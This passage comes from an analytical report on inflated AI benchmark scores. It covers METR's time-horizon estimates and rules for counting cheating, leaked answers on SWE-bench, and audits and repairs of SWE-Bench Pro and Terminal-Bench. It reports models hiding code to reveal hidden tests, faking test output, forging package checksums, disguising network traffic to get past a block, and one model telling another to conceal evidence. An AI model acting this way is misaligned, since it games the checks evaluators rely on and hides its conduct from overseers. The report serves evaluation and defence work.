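A few disputed runs on long tasks can change *h* a lot. If β is 0.5 and the agent passes 40% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, the formula gives a horizon of about 7 hours. If a reviewer restores enough passes to raise the rate to 60%, the horizon rises to 36 hours. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it used for these models, because the suite contained too few tasks of that length.

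METR searches for cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual review, and several people check the flagged runs before changing any grades. Its standard rule is to count attempts to cheat as failures. For GPT-5.4, Smith gives the result under both rules in an AI-generated news summary. METR (2026) published both for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, with a much larger difference:

| How METR counted detected cheating | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Growth |
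|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 5.7 hours | 11.3 hours | 2 times |
| As success | 13 hours | More than 270 hours | More than 20 times |

The horizon doubled once between the two models when cheating was counted as failure, and more than four times when it was counted as success. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same kind of scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

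Each rule makes an extreme assumption. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the agent could not have solved any of those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could have solved all of them. METR also tried discarding the runs, but this left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400. Even the estimate of 11.3 hours has an interval from 5 to 40.

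METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That is a sensible way to judge a model's risk when the main test has failed, but a forecaster can't use the conclusion as new evidence for the trend, because METR reached it partly by assuming that the trend had continued.

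Forecasters had already been revising their predictions based on uncertain estimates. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast for software "much too conservative". METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Opus 4.6 could have been barely ahead of Opus 4.5, at about five hours, or already past the year-end forecast.

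### Levels and doubling times

The growth rate of time horizons is easier to measure than their level, because an error that makes every horizon, say, three times too long doesn't change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

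That check did not concern cheating, and its reassuring result does not apply to an error that grows from model to model. ErnestScribbler notes a similar problem in the human data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, the error would change with task length and could alter the doubling time.

Equal multiples of a time horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. For longer tasks, difficulty rose steadily with length. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon tenfold from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

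In METR's maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes on SWE-bench Verified when scored by the tests and about 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers' verdicts. If difficulty is similarly flat on SWE-bench, a moderate difference in success rates could produce most of that sixfold gap. METR found the difference in doubling times too uncertain to interpret.

METR has since changed its task suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new estimates on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the additions as much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take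 a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Dividing a working week of about 40 hours by GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours would not give a growth rate, because the older figure comes from a different suite and depends on how cheating is scored.

### Revising an old claim

1. **Find the benchmark version and the environment.** The date of a run is not enough, because Cursor, like IQuestLab, was still using old images after SWE-bench's maintainers had repaired theirs. Changes other than leaks matter too. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and scores rose significantly when it re-ran key models. Its default graph now leaves out the older results, because a comparison across the upgrade would credit the models with the harness's improvement. METR's enlarged task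 suite of January 2026 likewise shortened its estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

2. **See which records survive.** Trajectories can show whether an agent retrieved an answer. If only the submitted patches survive, an auditor can re-grade them with better tests but usually can't tell how the agent arrived at them. If neither survives, the auditor has to run the model again, which is possible only while the developer still offers that version.

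3. **Use a range for each score.** Suppose an older model scored 60%, with retrieved passes on 5% of all tasks, and a newer one scored 80%, with retrieved passes on 20%. If neither could have solved any of those tasks unaided, their scores would be 55% and 60%. If both could have solved them all, the scores would stay at 60% and 80%. The reported rise of 20 points could then be anything from 0 to 25 points, since the share that each model could have solved may differ. Wrong passes and undeserved failures would widen the range. A sealed re-run of both models would narrow it.

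4. **Do not carry one model's correction over to another.** Subtracting Opus 4.8's gap of 9.1 points from Opus 4.6's standard score on Multilingual would give 67.2%, although Opus 4.6 actually scored 76.1% in the sealed harness. It would also bring back the false rise of 14.8 points, because subtracting the same amount from both scores leaves their difference unchanged. Even two effort settings of one model need separate corrections.

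5. **Redraw the line only through comparable points.** Both scores should come from the same version, environment and rule for cheating. If an older model has no comparable score, the graph should show two separate series, with no line joining them.

### Which earlier claims survive

Sceptics have good evidence against particular growth rates. On Multilingual, most of the apparent progress between two Claude models disappeared after sealing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon changed more than twentyfold depending on which rule METR chose. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with horizons measured on companies' internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are a reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast of useful work, but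 they do not measure inflation, because the companies' tasks are messier than the benchmarks'.

The same audits show that some of the progress was real. Opus 4.8 still beat Opus 4.6 by 6 points on Multilingual after the leaks were closed, and GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was still twice that of GPT-5.4 under METR's strictest rule. The maintainers in METR's study also accepted more patches from newer models overall.

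Score inflation may now be shrinking in some places, which would make reported trends too flat. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Scale AI audited, Claude Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Fable 5 but had more than twice as many passes without violations. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

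METR warned in June that a drop in visible misbehaviour could mean models had learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI had shared with METR included attempts by a model to tell another instance to conceal evidence. A sealed re-run helps here because, if the seal holds, its score doesn't depend on catching the agent misbehaving.

Developers have withdrawn some claims, among them OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and IQuestLab's original score on SWE-bench Verified.

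Other claims hold in a weaker form. Opus 4.8 is still the best model in Cursor's Multilingual comparison, though by a smaller margin than its standard score suggested. The SWE-bench team said in 2025 that leaked history had not changed the overall trends on SWE-bench Verified, which is consistent with the few cases CAISI later found in its own logs. It would be a mistake to extend that statement to models released in 2026 or to other benchmarks.

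Some publishers don't release enough information for others to recheck their claims. OpenAI reports that the best scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about 7 points a month, but doesn't provide the environments or trajectories behind either score. As a rough stress test, a forecaster could subtract 20.7 points, the largest gap in Cursor's study, from the later score and nothing from the earlier one. The rise would still be 36 points, so models probably improved substantially. But this isn't a corrected rate, because the 20.7-point gap was measured for Composer 2.5 and about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A usable rate would require rerunning both models on repaired tasks in the same sealed environment.

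## Repairing a benchmark and its leaderboard

After an audit finds unearned passes, a benchmark's maintainers can close the leak, change the leaderboard's rules, repair the tasks or retire the benchmark.

SWE-bench's maintainers closed the leak by replacing the container images, starting in September 2025, with new ones that lacked the later commits. They left the tasks and tests unchanged. The fix was quick, but it helped only people who downloaded the new images, which IQuestLab had not done. The maintainers also started building a website where anyone could search agents' runs.

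Terminal-Bench's maintainers changed the rules instead. Agents on version 2.0 can use the open internet, where solutions are available, so the maintainers try to detect afterwards whether an agent looked one up. Developers must submit trajectories, and a judge model reads those of passing runs. A run that exploited a loophole scores zero, but developers can dispute the verdict. The maintainers also plan to publish the judge so that developers can check their runs before submitting them, though a dishonest developer could use it to find cheats that it misses.

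Developers who alter the benchmark or give their agent task-specific help lose their whole entry. Terminal-Bench describes several cases. OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, OB-1, and apologised publicly after the maintainers removed its entry. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's tests during set-up. QuantFlow called this an accident. The maintainers removed the entry but invited the company to resubmit. ForgeCode's agent starts by writing itself an instruction file, and in several runs it downloaded the solution and put it in that file. The maintainers set the scores for those runs to zero.

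OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. On 23 February 2026 it called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. On 8 July it withdrew that recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI asked other evaluators to build replacements. Ganhotra (2026) objects in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks but not its verdicts on individual tasks. Anyone who wants to repair the tasks therefore has to repeat much of the review.

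### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, which built SWE-Bench Pro, released a repaired version with Reflection AI in October 2026. Dan and colleagues describe the repair, which went roughly as follows:

1. The team repaired 40 container images. An automated audit then flagged 387 of the 731 tasks, and engineers revised them until about 700 tasks passed the audit.
2. Two further audits used agents. In one, an agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference fix, and a human auditor reviewed the flags. This audit flagged 161 tasks. In the other, four agent set-ups attempted every task, and a judge model decided whether the agent or the task was to blame for each failure. It flagged 54 tasks, 39 of them new.
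3. Twenty-three contracted engineers spent 404 hours reviewing these 200 tasks, or about two hours per task. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks. In 26 of those cases, the audit had wrongly claimed that the instructions gave away the solution.
4. For each repaired instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference fix wrote a solution from the new text. The team kept the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests.
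5. A final review edited another 340 tasks, mostly in their grading files.

In total, the team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. On every remaining task, the reference fix passes and an empty patch fails.

The blind re-implementation in step 4 is a good check of whether the instructions contain enough information. It can't show whether the tests accept wrong work, because the engineer was trying to write a correct solution. The team discarded nearly all the tasks with weak tests instead of writing better tests for them, so any weak test the audits missed is still in the benchmark.

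The team also restricted network access during runs, so the container can now reach only the server that hosts the model. Before this change, 32 of Claude Opus 5's 642 runs had contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 had downloaded the project's own repository. In one run under the new rules, Gemini 3.8 Flash disguised a request to a package server as traffic to the model, but the network block stopped it.

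The harness now saves the agent's changes as a patch and grades them in a fresh container. The old harness ran the tests in the container the agent had used, where an agent could replace `python3` with a script that printed "PASSED" and pass without editing the project.

The fresh containers also exposed the forged packages. Projects in the Go programming language keep a list of checksums to confirm that each package is genuine. In three tasks, when Gemini 3.8 Flash couldn't download a package, it invented checksum entries or altered the stored packages. Claude Opus 5 and another model, Inkling, forged a package version with a false checksum.

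This check would miss a forgery inside the patch, such as an imitation of a missing library, so the team searches patches for signs of one. The network is also open again during grading, because 32 tasks download packages while their tests run. The agent's code runs then too, so it could in principle fetch an answer.

Claude Opus 5 now passes 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested passes 87.2%. The team also selected a Hard set of 51 tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even these tasks don't separate the top four systems. V2 is therefore of little use for ranking the best agents. Dan and colleagues argue that it is still useful for comparing smaller and cheaper models, and for checking that a new version of an agent hasn't become worse.

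### Why replaying an exploit is not enough

Maintainers usually test a repair by replaying the recorded exploit to confirm that it fails, and by checking that the reference fix still passes. Luo and colleagues at Scale AI followed three tasks through repair and found that a repair can pass both checks and still let agents reach the answer.

In a SWE-Bench Pro task from Ansible, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the fix from the repository's later history. The repair had to remove the fixing commit from the image that the harness ran. The commit's identifier also appeared in a configuration field, but deleting it there would have changed nothing because the harness never used that field. Once the commit was gone from the image, the recorded `git show` command failed, and new runs passed legitimately.

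The second task came from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work. The agent had to write a description of an industrial robot arm from files showing the shapes of its parts. Three models instead downloaded an existing description, each from a different repository. The researchers blocked all outside access, because blocking only those three addresses would have left every other copy available. They then gave each model three new attempts. Only one of the nine attempts passed. In that attempt, Claude Fable 5 measured the parts and worked out the position of each joint. The task was still solvable, but much harder than it had seemed from the original passes.

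The third case most clearly shows why new runs are necessary. A repair to another SWE-Bench Pro task removed the commit containing the fix, and the replayed command then failed as intended. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the image, and one of seven new attempts found it. The replay missed this copy because it only repeated a fixed set of commands, whereas an agent can try something else when a command fails. The researchers deleted the copy and ran the agents again. None of these runs reached the protected material, and one passed legitimately.

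New runs can also miss a leak. If agents find a leak once in seven attempts, eight attempts will all miss it 29% of the time, and it takes about 20 attempts to bring that below 5%. Searching the image for text from the hidden tests would have found the copy without running any agents. Maintainers should search first, then use new runs to find what the search missed. They also need the new runs to show that an agent can still solve the task honestly.

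These are only three tasks from two benchmarks, so they show that a repair can fail in this way, not how often it does.

### Wrong patches that still pass after repair

Rajan attacked four recent benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model usually attempted each task twice, once with only the information an ordinary agent receives and once with the tests as well. An attack that passed the original grading counted only if it then failed a new test, or a corrected grader, that the reference solution passed.

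| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Tasks that accepted wrong work |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 |

The 100 V2 tasks were a sample from its 642, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably between 16% and 32%. In one task, the agent had to write a program that rewrites database queries, but a lookup table of the 16 tested queries and their answers passed. In another, a security option was supposed to reject untrusted arguments, but a version that rejected only the two arguments in the tests passed.

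On another 35 tasks, a patch passed but Rajan's checks couldn't settle whether it was correct. If all of those patches were wrong, the total would rise from 23 tasks to 58. Models made all the judgements about whether a patch was wrong, though anyone can rerun the new tests.

This result makes a score of 99.4% weaker evidence than it appears. The result doesn't mean that 23% of agents' passes on V2 are wrong, because Sonnet 5.5 was trying to pass without solving the task, and it saw the tests in one of its two attempts.

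The lower figure for DeepSWE doesn't prove that its tests are stronger, because the attacker may have struggled to get any patch to pass on such long tasks. TestJack refuted a larger share of ordinary passes on DeepSWE than on the original SWE-Bench Pro.

Terminal-Bench's repair also left wrong passes in place. According to Rajan, version 2.1 fixed none of the grader faults behind the four found in the earlier audit of Terminal-Bench 2. Each confirmed attack in the table now has a test or grader change that blocks it. Rajan has sent DeepSWE's maintainers a proposed repair for each of the nine tasks.

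### Hardening graders automatically

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* extends the method of Zhong and colleagues, in which one agent attacks a grader and another repairs it. The new system first moves the grader into a separate container and copies over only the files it needs to check. The attacking agent then reads the grader's code and looks for a way to pass without doing the task. After each successful attack, the repairing agent proposes a fix.

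The system accepts a repair only after three checks. A model reviews the change, known honest solutions must still pass, and a new agent must be able to solve the task from its instructions. On one task, the third check caught a faulty repair. The repair accepted all 11 saved solutions but would have rejected a new correct one, because it no longer copied over a file that the new solution needed.

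The researchers used a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to harden 102 Terminal-Bench tasks and a stronger one, Claude Opus 5, to test the result:

| Share of Claude Opus 5's attempts | Original grader | Grader in a separate container | After up to 15 rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks that succeeded with known exploits described | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
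| Attacks that succeeded with the grader's code shown | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts that passed | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Moving the grader, the simpler of the two changes, accounted for more than two thirds of the fall from 69.9% to 12.1%. The repairs were still important, because the move barely reduced the success rate of an attacker who could read the grader's code. Even after the repairs, that attacker succeeded in 63.1% of attempts. Public benchmarks usually publish their graders, so maintainers shouldn't rely on the 12.1% figure alone.

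When the researchers removed the three checks, attacks without hints succeeded only 7.5% of the time, but only 71.2% of honest attempts passed. Attacks failed more often partly because the graders also rejected correct work. Maintainers who report only the attack rate could therefore conclude that a grader has improved when it has become worse.

The 102 tasks aren't typical of the benchmark, because the researchers chose tasks that Luna could solve and that already had confirmed honest solutions. The number of tasks that needed hardening is also uncertain. The paper counts 47 exploitable tasks among the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0, but Zhong and colleagues counted 13. Both papers report the same total of 3,632 cheating runs.

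### What happens to old scores

After repairing a benchmark, maintainers have to decide what to do with the scores already on the leaderboard. Re-grading old submissions is the easiest way to correct those scores, but whether it works depends on what the repair changed.

| What the repair changed | Can maintainers re-grade the old submission? |
|---|---|
| Tests or grading files | Yes, if they still have it |
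| Instructions | No, because the agent might have written something else |
| Access to the answer | No, because a copied fix is correct and still passes |
| Time or memory limits | No, because the agent might have finished the task |

SWE-Bench Pro V2 changed the instructions, the grading and the agents' network access. The rise in the best score from 80.3% on the original version to 99.4% on V2 therefore does not measure progress.

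Deleting an entry is appropriate when the developer supplied the answers, as OpenBlock did, because the score barely reflects the agent's ability. But deletion removes evidence that later auditors may want. Terminal-Bench partly avoids this loss by publishing what it removed and why.

Adding a warning label to a benchmark preserves the evidence. Epoch AI keeps its SWE-bench Verified page online but marks the benchmark "Flawed". Developers sometimes add warnings themselves. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted evidence of memorisation beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score. Such a note is honest, but a buyer can't tell from it whether the score is too high by one point or twenty, and people can easily leave it out when they copy the score into a sales presentation.

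Leaving an old score unmarked is the worst choice unless someone has checked the runs behind it, because readers will assume it was earned under the current rules. At a minimum, the leaderboard should show the benchmark version beside each score and rank scores from different versions separately.

### The cost of keeping a benchmark sound

Agents can't look up published answers to private tasks. Cursor prefers private tasks because agents can then use the web as they would in real work. However, outsiders can't check the results. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI didn't describe the tasks or give scores for other companies' models. Private benchmarks can also have weak tests or unfair instructions, and OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro only because its tasks were public.

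Maintainers can also limit memorisation of published answers by continually collecting new tasks, as *SWE-rebench* does automatically. But Buchanan and colleagues point out that this doesn't repair tasks that break after release. Each new set may also be easier or harder than the last, so higher scores don't necessarily mean that agents have improved.

Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases with a public record of every change, as is normal for software. The main cost of a new release is rerunning the agents. Dan and colleagues spent an average of $2.90 per task on their Claude Code runs, so one run through V2's 642 tasks costs about $1,900. That is much less than the cost of 404 hours of engineers' time, but the total rises quickly when many agents are each run several times. A small developer may not be able to afford to rerun its agent on every new version, and some older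 models will no longer be available to rerun.

Even a carefully repaired release needs further audits. Buchanan and colleagues count 12 of the 28 tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.1 as having broken after release. Regularly rerunning the reference solutions catches most of these faults with little effort, but it doesn't catch weak tests, because the reference solutions pass those too.

Agents can reduce the work of looking for other faults, but people still have to review what they find. Buchanan and colleagues compared their auditing agents' reports with the final list of repairs. The agents found 20 of the 28 faulty tasks and raised 15 false alarms. These figures probably overstate the agents' accuracy, because their reports helped to produce the list. On 34 tasks from another benchmark, Harbor-Index, people confirmed 12 of the agents' 14 reports but also found faults that the agents had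 missed, including a wrong reference answer. The Terminal-Bench workflow lets agents propose repairs but not apply them.

Attack audits cost little to run. Rajan's execution checks on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, including three rounds of attacks, cost $14.36 in model fees. Maintainers could afford to repeat such an audit before every release and whenever a much stronger model appears. It takes more work to decide whether each disputed patch is wrong and to write a test that rejects it without rejecting correct work.

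Ganhotra proposes that leaderboards publish an audit trail with every score. The trail would include the results of any audits, the unstated requirements in the tests, the precautions against leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Companies would have to provide the same information for their internal benchmarks. They could provide much of it without releasing the tasks, but readers would still have to trust the company's account unless an outside auditor could see the tasks.
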